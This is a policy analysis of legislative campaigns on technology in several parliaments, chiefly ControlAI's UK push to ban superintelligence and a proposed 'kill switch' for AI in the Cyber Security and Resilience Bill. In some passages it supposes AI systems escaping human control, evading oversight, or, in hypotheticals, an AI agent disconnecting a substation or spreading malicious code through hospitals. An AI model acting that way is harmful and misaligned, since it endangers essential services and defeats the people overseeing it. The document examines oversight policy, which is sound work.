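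MPs disagreed about how much of Miville-Dechêne's proposal the government had adopted. Rosemarie Falk, the Conservative sponsor of S-209 in the House, said that C-34 covered social media and chatbots but left out companies that publish pornography themselves. Larouche said C-34 covered major pornography sites. If Falk is right, the government accepted age checks without applying them to the companies Miville-Dechêne had been trying to regulate since 2020.

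### Superintelligence in Canada

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began briefing Canadian legislators in about August 2025. By its own count, it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, more than a quarter of all members of the two Houses. One employee, the AI researcher Samuel Buteau, briefed 34 of them in February 2026.

lgonza and a co-author, who work with ControlAI, credit these meetings with several committee hearings. The dates support only part of that claim. The House ethics committee agreed to study AI on 17 September 2025, a few weeks after the briefings began, and the Senate authorised another study on 2 October. Both studies were about AI in general, and legislators had plenty of other reasons to want them. ControlAI may have had more influence on whom the committees invited and what members asked.

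On 2 February 2026 the ethics committee heard from Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, and from the researcher David Krueger (openparliament.ca). The AI minister, Evan Solomon, appeared three days later (Canadian House of Commons, *Evidence*, 2026). ControlAI has also testified to two committees in each House. Its witnesses included its United States director, Connor Leahy, who appears in a Senate of Canada transcript from April.

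In June 2026 the Senate of Canada's social affairs committee published the parliamentary report that comes closest to ControlAI's concerns, although ControlAI did not testify before the committee. In this interim report, the committee urged the government to adopt a comprehensive legal framework for AI, with testing before release and an independent regulator. None of its seven recommendations would prohibit superintelligence, but it listed the "existential threat" from superintelligence's potential development as a priority for future study, along with emergency planning and global governance.

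Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, had told the committee that nobody knows whether people could control digital beings more intelligent than themselves. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, also testified. Their testimony is enough to explain why the committee put superintelligence on its list. But at least one committee member, Paulette Senior, signed ControlAI's statement, so the campaign may have had some influence in private. The committee's final report is due by the end of December 2026.

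The Senate of Canada's human rights committee, which did hear from ControlAI, also published a report, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Its summary covers lost jobs, workplace surveillance and discrimination by algorithms.

Committees in the House have been slower. In April the ethics committee's chair said that competing priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship were delaying its work on AI (The Wire Report, *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee*, 2026). The industry committee finished its hearings on 16 June, and Giuliani (2026) expected a report in the autumn. On 1 December, Legree's *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* (2026) reported cross-party interest in a permanent AI committee. Such a committee would give these members a place to pursue the subject but would not change the law.

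In its *Campaign Statement*, ControlAI goes much further than the Senate committee did and asks Canada to seek an international ban on building superintelligence, with checks that countries comply. More than 30 MPs and senators supported the statement at its launch, days before the government published its national AI strategy on 4 June 2026. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* names only 16 of them. One of the 16, Martin Champoux, signed for all the Bloc's MPs, so the larger total probably counts every Bloc MP.

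Only three of the named MPs are Liberals: Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault. All three are former ministers, which may help them be heard, but three votes seldom decide anything in a House of 343. The Bloc's support matters more than a list of individual names because the whole party has taken a position. This also means the campaign is not purely a backbench coalition.

The government has not accepted the demand. Asked at a conference in September whether AI poses an existential risk, Solomon replied, "We take all the risks seriously" (The Canadian Press, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026). He announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in safe AI research by Bengio and his organisation LawZero. The prime minister, Mark Carney, called for an international "technology stability board" modelled on the body that coordinates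 financial regulators.

Carney's idea and the statement both rely on international cooperation, but a coordinating board is much weaker than a ban. He also proposed it just after a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warned publicly of extinction and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Those events explain the timing better than the June statement does. By 10 November Canada had also joined an AI safety declaration, which Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* (2026) suggested would be hard to enforce. The Canadian campaign has clearly won attention, but it has not won a promise to seek a prohibition.

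### Australia's social media age limit

Backbenchers had little to do with Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s. In May 2024 Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, asked a former chief justice, Robert French, to work out how the state could legislate. News Corp's newspapers began campaigning for a minimum age of 16 the same month. In June the federal opposition leader, Peter Dutton, promised a ban within 100 days of taking office. Anthony Albanese's Labor government announced in September that it would legislate, and settled on 16 in November.

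A cross-party committee spent months studying social media and did not recommend a ban in its final report, published on 18 November. Three days later, the government introduced a bill to impose one. Both houses passed it within about a week, the House by 102 votes to 13 and the Senate by 34 to 19. The Greens and many independents voted against it. Some of the independents, including Zoe Daniel, wanted to give platforms a general duty of care towards their users instead.

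As with Britain's climate law, competition between the main parties explains the speed better than a coalition of members does. After Dutton's promise, Labor risked looking less concerned about children than its rival. Malinauskas, himself from Labor, made the idea easier for the party to accept.

Labor needed opposition votes in the Senate, and the opposition obtained one change there, a clause that stops platforms from insisting on government identity documents. Some opposition backbenchers had worried about privacy and may deserve part of the credit, but their leaders did the bargaining, and could do so because they controlled a block of votes.

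Kate Chaney, an independent MP from Western Australia, introduced a bill in July 2025 on AI tools for making child sexual abuse material. Existing law banned possessing the material but not the tools designed to make it. Her bill would have made it an offence to download or supply such a tool, or to collect data to train one, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. Chaney had no bloc of votes behind her, and Labor, which had just won 94 of the 150 seats in the House, did not need her vote.

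The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, said the government would consider the proposal. About five weeks after Chaney introduced her bill, the communications minister, Anika Wells, announced plans to restrict "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Wells intended to put the duty on technology companies, whereas Chaney's bill would have created criminal offences for people who use or supply the tools. Chaney may have hastened the announcement, but the timing alone does not show that she did, because Australia's online safety regulator had also been warning about these apps.

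### Two members' bills in New Zealand

In May 2025 Catherine Wedd, a backbencher from New Zealand's governing National Party, proposed a minimum age of 16 for social media, based on Australia's. Her bill began as a member's bill because ACT, one of National's two coalition partners, would not support it as a government bill. The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, announced it himself. Within days he added the policy to the government's programme and asked the education minister, Erica Stanford, to lead the work.

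Wedd's bill is therefore weak evidence of what backbenchers can achieve by themselves. Her leader supported it from the start and used it to promote a policy that he could not get through his coalition. Anyone counting members' bills that a government later adopted would still record it as a success.

Laura McClure, an ACT backbencher, had less help. That same month she held up a fake nude picture of herself in parliament to show how quickly she had made it with AI. Her bill would extend the law on sharing intimate recordings to synthetic images. It would cost technology companies little and her party was in government, but ministers did not take the bill over, so she had to rely on the ballot. By the end of 2025 the ballot had drawn both her bill and Wedd's.

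Owen got much faster results in Britain with a similar proposal. Unlike McClure, she had a suitable government bill to amend, a chamber where ministers could lose a vote, and a manifesto promise to quote.

### What the comparison suggests

The table shows how each proposal started and how far it went.

| Proposal | Government's votes at the time | Who pressed for it | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|
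| Age checks for pornography, Canada | No majority when S-210 passed second reading | Independent senator, opposition parties | S-210 fell before third reading; the government proposed related rules |
| Ban on superintelligence, Canada | Elected without a majority in 2025 | Campaign group, one whole party, some individuals | Committee hearings and a topic for future study |
| Social media age limit, Australia | Majority in the House only | State premier, opposition leader, newspapers | Government Act in 2024 |
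| AI tools for child abuse material, Australia | Large majority in the House only | Independent MP | Government plan with a related aim |
| Social media age limit, New Zealand | Coalition majority, partners divided | Governing-party backbencher and prime minister | Added to the government's programme |
| Sexual deepfakes, New Zealand | Coalition majority | Governing-party backbencher | Drawn from the ballot |

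Canada was the only one of the three countries where a coalition defeated the government on one of these proposals, and the government had no majority at the time. Such a win seems much easier under a minority government, as expected, because fewer government members have to rebel. But S-210 still ran out of time to finish its remaining stages, even with the votes of three opposition parties.

A strong upper house appears to help whoever controls the votes the government lacks, which in Australia was the opposition's leadership. Canada's Senate helped in a different way, by letting an independent member introduce a bill and reintroduce it after it fell. Owen took her proposal to a chamber where the government was weaker, but McClure could not do the same because New Zealand has no second chamber.

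Proportional voting may shift bargaining from individual members to parties. ACT could stop Wedd's bill from starting as a government bill because National needed ACT's seats, whereas a backbencher who objected alone would have had far less effect. Coalitions of individual members may therefore matter less in New Zealand than in Britain, where one party usually governs and its own rebels are the main threat.

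How parliaments allocate time for members' bills seems to matter less than support from a party leader. Wedd's policy was on the government's programme months before her bill was drawn from the ballot. The draw mattered much more for McClure, who lacked that support.

These are suggestions, because six cases can't separate the effects of the four conditions. New Zealand differs from Canada in its voting system, number of chambers and ballot, so any of these could explain a difference between them. Four conditions with two values each give 16 combinations, and three countries can supply only a few. The six proposals also all made the news, while a full list of technology bills in each parliament would include many obscure ones.

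The cases are also not independent. Wedd copied Australia, and both Canada's C-34 and the British ban on social media for under-16s followed the Australian law. The age limit has become government policy in four parliaments with very different rules. This suggests that no single rule was decisive and that worried parents and a foreign example mattered more.

Research on informal groups is of little use here. Paul Thomas's doctoral thesis, *Across Enemy Lines* (2016), compares all-party groups in Canada, Ontario, Scotland and Westminster, but it does not cover Australia or New Zealand. Larouche, who spoke for the Bloc on S-209, said she co-chairs Canada's all-party group against modern slavery and human trafficking. That work may have informed her speech, but her party had already voted for the previous bill.

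## The campaign for a law on superintelligence: signatures and a private member's bill

ControlAI began briefing British politicians in late 2024, several months before it started in Canada. Its British supporters have since signed a statement, held debates in the Lords, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and written to the prime minister. The government has refused to back the bill.

### The statement and the briefings

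Politicians who sign ControlAI's statement agree that scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They also agree that specialised AI is good for growth and medicine, while superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

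That promise comes from Labour's 2024 manifesto, which Sobel, a Labour MP, quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Labour MPs could sign without much risk, since they were asking their own government to keep a promise they had all stood on. The statement does not mention a ban, and compulsory testing or licensing would satisfy it.

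About three ControlAI employees recruited the signatories, mostly by writing to politicians they had never met. The employees asked for a meeting, explained the risk and requested a signature, then encouraged supporters to speak publicly and act in Parliament. ControlAI counted more than 100 supporters in December 2025 and 125 by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

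According to lgonza and a co-author, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by then, and about 48.5 per cent of the politicians it met who were not already supporters signed afterwards. If each of 160 meetings had been with a different politician who had yet to sign, that rate would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so supporters probably signed by email or before their meeting began.

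ControlAI's sign-up rate is much higher than the 13.5 per cent in Zelizer's experiment with briefings, but ControlAI, unlike Zelizer, has no figure for how often legislators sign without a briefing. Politicians who accept a meeting about human extinction are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation, and some of them would have signed if ControlAI had sent them only the text.

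Public pressure added few signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza and the co-author attribute five to ten signatures to them, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. During the Big Ask, about 200 postcards from constituents seemed enough to win over an MP, and MPs know that a postcard takes more effort than an email.

Some supporters did become more active. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a Lords debate on keeping advanced AI controllable. He cited a warning by the head of MI5 about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In February another Labour signatory, Baroness Berger, asked when superintelligence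 might arrive. The minister told her that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts this pattern, in which free research and drafting help sympathetic members do more. None of the three exchanges could end in a vote on policy.

### How fast the campaign recruited

In May 2026, lgonza and a co-author published an evaluation of ControlAI on the Effective Altruism Forum. They compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns, mainly by how quickly each recruited supporters, but also considered staff numbers and how well known each issue was at the start. They concluded that ControlAI was at or near the top for speed and had fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. They recommended that donors give it more money.

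Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They call this "an obvious potential conflict of interest" and published their work partly so others could criticise it.

Several of the eight comparisons are of little use for judging how hard it is to recruit MPs. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months through an online form. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counts members of all-party groups it has worked with over 40 years. The Conservative Environment Network asks MPs only to support broad principles, and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group consisted of Conservative MPs who wrote open letters.

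The other three campaigns asked MPs to support a specific demand, as ControlAI does. The table uses the evaluation's figures for MPs and for staff who worked on Parliament. For the Big Ask, however, it counts the 18 months it took to collect the signatures, while the evaluation counts the three and a half years until the Climate Change Act passed.

| Campaign | MPs | Months | MPs per month | MPs per month for each parliamentary worker |
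|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask | 412 | 18 | 22.9 | 1.1–2.3 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 66 | 2.9 | 1.5–2.9 |
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 | About 1.0 |

On these figures, ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. Its high ranking depends on including peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Leaving them out is a little unfair, because the same three employees recruited them too. If all 125 count, each employee recruited about 2.6 politicians a month, a rate similar to those of the other campaigns. Zero Hour's average may also have fallen over time, since the supporters who are easiest to recruit usually sign first. The Big Ask and Zero Hour had many volunteers, whom the staff figures mostly omit.

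The best argument for the evaluation's conclusion is that ControlAI's subject was new. When it started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. The other campaigns dealt with issues that MPs already knew. But novelty can also make recruitment easier, because MPs can sign before their party takes a position that signing would contradict.

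lgonza and the co-author also examined who was lobbying on the other side. Official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 record at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the technology department alone there were 314, or about five a week. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 for everyone outside the industry combined.

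These figures do not show that the meetings changed policy. The writers point out that ministers are supposed to meet companies, and that ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. It had also briefed the prime minister's office, which matters more than one extra meeting with a junior minister. Still, the count suggests that ministers heard the industry's objections far more often than the campaign's case, so a minister was unlikely to learn of the risk from ControlAI and act on it without pressure from MPs.

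Recruiting supporters quickly is of little use unless their support changes what the government does. The evaluation concedes that "much remains to be seen" about whether signatures will lead to law, and that the People's Pledge contributed to a much bigger change than ControlAI has. It also warns that the campaigns ran in different decades and asked for commitments of different strength. Yet it recommends funding ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. That conclusion needs an estimate of how much each signature raises the chance of a law, which the speed of recruitment cannot provide.

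The government's position changed little while the number of signatures grew. In December 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", in an answer published by Parallel Parliament as *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That month Sobel complained that ministers had yet to introduce the promised bill. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the government mentioned its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and a bill to make regulation support growth. By then the campaign had won attention, but Labour had still not kept its promise of binding regulation, which it had made before ControlAI's briefings began.

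### Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel, who had signed the statement, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill under the Ten Minute Rule on 8 September 2026 (UK Parliament, *What's on*, 2026). ControlAI had written the bill and published the text the day before, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel told MPs that nobody "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control" (quoted in Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

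ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the danger it poses rather than by comparison with human intelligence. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

Testing for that ability safely would be hard, and a ban would be too late once a system had demonstrated it. The draft therefore also restricts three kinds of "precursor".

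| Precursor | What the draft covers | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Designated suppliers must record who uses it and report to the government |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies, all without meaningful human direction | Developers must take precautions against improving them |
| Accelerants | AI research that AI systems carry out largely on their own | A crime to pursue it intentionally |

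Under the bill, anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence, or helped to, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18m or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally have to order the model destroyed. The home secretary could also order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule. Ministers would have to seek a worldwide ban by treaty.

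The rules on precursor skills would affect work unrelated to superintelligence. Suppose a London company trains a model to break into hospital networks so that hospitals can fix the weaknesses. If the model becomes much better at breaking in by itself, the company would have deliberately improved a precursor skill, and its good intentions would be no defence. If the improvement is an accidental result of more general training, prosecutors would have to prove recklessness. The law would presume that there had been a substantial risk, but prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would not have gone ahead.

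Under the rule on automated research, a laboratory could let AI systems design and run experiments only if a person approved the aims and methods before each important stage. The systems could not choose the next stage themselves.

Bernie Sanders's American bill to ban superintelligence also restricts precursors, and one objection to it also applies to the British draft. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. ControlAI's draft partly avoids this problem because it targets improvements in the four skills, so an existing model could usually stay on the market. But developers would find it difficult to make their next general-purpose model better without improving at least one of those skills.

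The bill's text would also need more work before it could become law. For example, the clause that sets the penalty for ignoring the required precautions cites the wrong subsection. A government department would correct such mistakes if it adopted the bill, but a backbencher has to find help elsewhere.

### The refusal, the letter and the second reading

The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security.

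Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement. According to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026), the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

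The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the statement, because its signatories endorsed a particular bill. It had fewer signatories ("more than 70") than the statement, which 93 people at Westminster had signed by May. At least one person who signed the letter, the broadcaster and peer Floella Benjamin, is not on ControlAI's published list of supporters. So more than 20 of the 93 did not sign the letter, unless "more than 70" considerably understated the total. Some may have been away or not been asked, while others may want regulation without a ban.

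Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November. In late October, UK Parliament listed it 12th of the day's 28 bills. MPs almost certainly did not reach it, because the bills listed sixth to tenth, all from the Conservative MP Christopher Chope, were back on UK Parliament's list for 4 December, still waiting for a second reading. Even if the clerk had read out the title of Sobel's bill at 2.30, one objection would have stopped it.

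The bill was not on the December list. Sobel can seek another Friday for it, but bills from the ballot will usually come first, and Ten Minute Rule bills very rarely become law. Before introducing the bill, Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". Sobel did not present it as likely to pass.

### Lord Holmes's bill

Another backbencher, the Conservative peer Chris Holmes, had already tried a broader and milder approach with his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, first introduced in November 2023. It would have created an AI authority to coordinate existing regulators and find gaps in the rules, and required businesses that develop or use AI to appoint a responsible officer. The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament was dissolved later that month for the general election.

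Holmes reintroduced his bill on 4 March 2025. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) records only a formal first reading, and the bill fell when the session ended in April 2026. In a short debate that June, he asked ministers to assess the case for a cross-sector AI bill, according to Parallel Parliament.

Holmes proposed much less than Sobel, with no penalty of life imprisonment, but the government did not adopt his bill either. This suggests that the severity of Sobel's ban is only part of his problem, since even a moderate private member's bill can fail if ministers do not want it. Holmes did get his first bill through one House, which allowed peers to examine it in detail.

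People who want AI legislation do not form a single coalition. The 44 peers on ControlAI's list include Jonathan Camrose, a former AI minister, but not his party colleague Holmes.

### Counting the votes

ControlAI's website lists 44 MPs, 25 of whom were elected for Labour. The others are five MPs from the Scottish National Party, four each from the Greens and Plaid Cymru, three Conservatives, and one each from the Liberal Democrats, the Alliance Party and the Social Democratic and Labour Party.

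On the August figures, defeating the government would take 84 Labour rebels, just over half its majority, if every opposition MP voted with them. The 25 Labour signatories are 30 per cent of that number. If they all rebelled and the opposition was united, the government would still win by 378 votes to 261, and the 261 already include the 19 other signatories.

A united opposition is unlikely. Only three Conservatives are on the list, and their party has no obvious reason to support a ban on a technology that companies want to develop in Britain. If 100 opposition MPs stayed away, the coalition would need 134 Labour rebels.

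The 25 would not necessarily all rebel, either. They signed a request to fulfil a manifesto promise, and voting for a ban against a three-line whip would be much riskier. At least four have taken such risks before. John McDonnell lost the Labour whip in July 2024, and Rachael Maskell, Neil Duncan-Jordan and Brian Leishman lost it a year later. These four are more likely to follow their signatures with a rebellion, but the whips may worry less about them than about normally loyal signatories, because the government already expects trouble from the four.

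If Labour MPs kept signing at the average rate of the first 16 months, the list would reach 84 in the summer of 2029, around the time the next general election is due. Signatures may come faster if AI becomes a bigger public issue. The 126 Labour MPs who joined the welfare revolt signed much more quickly because they faced an imminent vote on a bill that would affect many of their constituents.

ControlAI's support in the Lords may be more useful. The 44 peers it names as supporters include several former ministers and Beeban Kidron, who led the Lords in defeating the government over AI and copyright. They are too few to win a vote alone, but peers from every party can be persuaded to join them. They cannot vote on Sobel's bill, however, until it passes the Commons.

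### Whether to ask for a ban

Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary and one of the signatories, compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Before the first nuclear test, scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extremely unlikely. He argues that leading scientists have found no such reassurance about superintelligence and warn that nobody knows how to control it. A nuclear weapon also cannot copy itself or resist being switched off.

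His comparison shows why a developer should have to offer strong evidence of safety before building such a system, but it does not settle how likely the danger is. The scientists in 1945 could calculate the risk from known physics, while researchers have no comparable calculation for a kind of AI that does not yet exist. Supporters of a ban think this uncertainty is a reason to stop, because the worst mistake would be irreversible. Opponents can reply that the same uncertainty makes it hard to justify imprisoning people for research that might be harmless and useful.

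Browne had previously signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. ControlAI's draft contains neither condition. Even if researchers solved the control problem, Parliament would still have to change the law before anyone could legally build a system that met the definition.

The government told Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative peer who had signed the letter, that it prefers to regulate most AI "at the point of use" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Under this approach, the medicines regulator deals with a system that reads hospital scans, and the financial regulator with one that approves loans. A model that is harmless in one use may be dangerous in another, and these regulators know their own fields. Ministers can also avoid putting into law technical definitions that soon go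 out of date.

This is a good argument against one set of detailed rules for every use of AI, but a much weaker one against a law for the few developers of the most advanced models. If a model can escape control while its developer is still testing it, the damage may happen before there is any use to regulate. The AI Security Institute could warn the government, but Browne points out that companies choose whether to let it test their models. The government's answer covers only "most" AI systems, and Labour's own manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that this approach leaves out.

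A British ban would do little by itself to stop superintelligence being developed elsewhere. Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. ControlAI's draft applies only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the UK. A London team that designed a model for training in Texas might commit an offence, but the company could avoid the law by moving the team to California. Britain could then lose jobs and expertise without making superintelligence less likely.

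Browne accepts that this is "not a security problem we can solve alone". He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first and then persuade others to join. He argues that no government has an interest in a technology that would take power away from all of them. That is true if every government believes the technology would be uncontrollable. But a government that expects to control it, or fears that a rival will, has a strong reason to keep developing it.

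Even supporters of an international agreement admit that it would have drawbacks for the countries whose participation matters most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that under its plan America would give up its lead in AI, industry and financial markets would bear costs, and inspections could leak sensitive information. The plan's proponents think a race would be worse. Pinsent Masons considers Sanders's ban unlikely to make progress in Washington because the Trump administration and the Republicans in Congress favour AI development.

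One country's law can encourage others to act, as Australia's age limit for social media did. But Australia could expect its law to protect Australian children whatever other countries decided, whereas a British ban on superintelligence would protect people in Britain only if the countries with the leading developers also stopped developing it. The ban's value therefore depends mostly on diplomacy. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. That principle falls well short of the treaty his backbenchers had asked for.

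A demand for a ban is clear, so supporters can easily tell whether the government has accepted it, and it may make compulsory testing look moderate. But it also gives ministers an easy reason to refuse, and it may drive away MPs who would have supported a smaller step. The online safety and Huawei rebels asked for changes the government could make without abandoning its wider policy. A ban on superintelligence would conflict more directly with the government's hopes for investment and growth.

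Parts of the bill would be easier for ministers to accept. They could require large suppliers of computing power to keep records, prepare emergency plans, or take powers to stop a dangerous system without banning superintelligence. Sobel and 11 other MPs had already proposed emergency shutdown powers in March 2026, as an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

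## How AI clauses entered the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Unlike Sobel's ban, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was a government bill that was likely to pass. Backbenchers who supported AI regulation used it to propose an AI "kill switch", which the government rejected in September 2026. In October, ministers tabled their own AI clause, which would let the government inspect AI companies and make developers test their models. The bill is the closest test so far of whether backbenchers can influence law on frontier AI.

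### A bill about essential services

The bill updates 2018 regulations, inherited from the European Union, that require providers of essential services such as health care, energy and drinking water to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told peers that the bill would extend these rules to data centres above a certain threshold and to medium-sized and large companies that manage other organisations' IT. It also covers "critical suppliers", on which these organisations depend.

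The bill moved slowly, which gave campaigners time. The government introduced it in 2025, after years of preparation, and MPs had not finished with it when the session ended in April 2026. In the King's Speech of 13 May, the government confirmed that the bill would carry over into the next session (Osborne Clarke, *Cyber security*, 2026).

MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* reported that senior lawmakers thought the bill did not deal effectively with AI. Several members tried to change that. In February, the Conservative spokesperson Ben Spencer proposed that the incident-reporting rules should take account of new kinds of AI failure, even when someone had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026)). Under his proposal, if an AI agent at a power company tried to disconnect a substation and an engineer stopped it, the regulator could still learn from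 the failure.

Amendment 6, which MPs debated in June, would have required the team that receives incident reports to send technical information about AI incidents to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours. Both amendments refer to "autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning". The phrase is unusual, so either the second amendment's wording was copied from the first or both came from the same outside briefing.

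In August, Beeban Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included language models and chatbots (UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026)).

### Sobel's kill switch

Sobel's proposal was new clause 12 (NC12). By 3 June it had 11 other sponsors, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Seven were Labour MPs and two were Conservatives, including the former science minister George Freeman. The others were Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. ControlAI worked with Sobel on the amendment.

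NC12 would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, in an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised a computer system covered by the rules, and that AI had caused or contributed to the compromise. The AI system also had to be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. The compromise had to pose a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

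If an AI agent running in a British data centre had spread malicious code through hospital networks and stopped operations across the country, a minister could have ordered the data centre to switch off that agent or, if necessary, everything else in the building. The minister would have had to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed to obey such an order, hold regular exercises and fix the cause before restarting. If the government enforced these rules, for example by closing premises, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation.

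NC12 was less powerful than its supporters suggested. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said the clause would also help if the government believed superintelligent AI "is being developed on UK soil" (Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). But a model that a laboratory was still testing in private would not have met the availability condition, and the minister had to wait until a compromise had occurred. These limits matter because campaigners for a ban worry most about a system that escapes control before its release.

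ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* stressed that the clause "could be the first time that superintelligence is defined in law". The clause mentioned the term only in a duty to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies. One of those causes was the development of AI that could threaten national security by itself, evade human control and destabilise international relations, with "superintelligent AI" as an example. This was not quite a definition, and the shutdown power did not depend on it.

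The clause also stated that regulations "may" create the shutdown power. If MPs had passed it, ministers would have had to publish the reports and some guidance but could have chosen not to create the power. Peers had objected to the same word in the law on children's social media.

MPs debated NC12 on 16 June with 18 other new clauses, as Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows. Many speakers were more concerned about recent attacks on Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer, or about Britain's dependence on American cloud companies. Victoria Collins, who opened the debate for the Liberal Democrats, did not mention NC12 and instead asked MPs to vote for a "digital sovereignty" strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology. Other MPs feared that China could use hidden kill switches to disable imported buses or energy equipment. A shutdown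 system for data centres would need strong protection against similar misuse.

The government had not endorsed NC12, and the bill reached the Lords on 17 June (Hansard) without it. Its sponsors posed little threat to the government because only eight of them, counting Sobel, were Labour MPs. On the August figures, defeating the government would have taken another 76 Labour MPs as well as every opposition vote.

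### From refusal to a government clause

Peers had taken up the idea by early September. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a kill-switch amendment in the Lords, and TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* linked it to Sobel's efforts and to ControlAI. The threat of defeat was more serious in the Lords.

The government rejected the kill switch within days. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or companies developed others there (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), relaying the BBC). The title of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, is a blunter version of this argument. The argument is fair for a model that runs abroad but weaker for the emergency that NC12 described, in which a system in a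 British data centre is already damaging British hospitals, because switching it off would at least stop that system.

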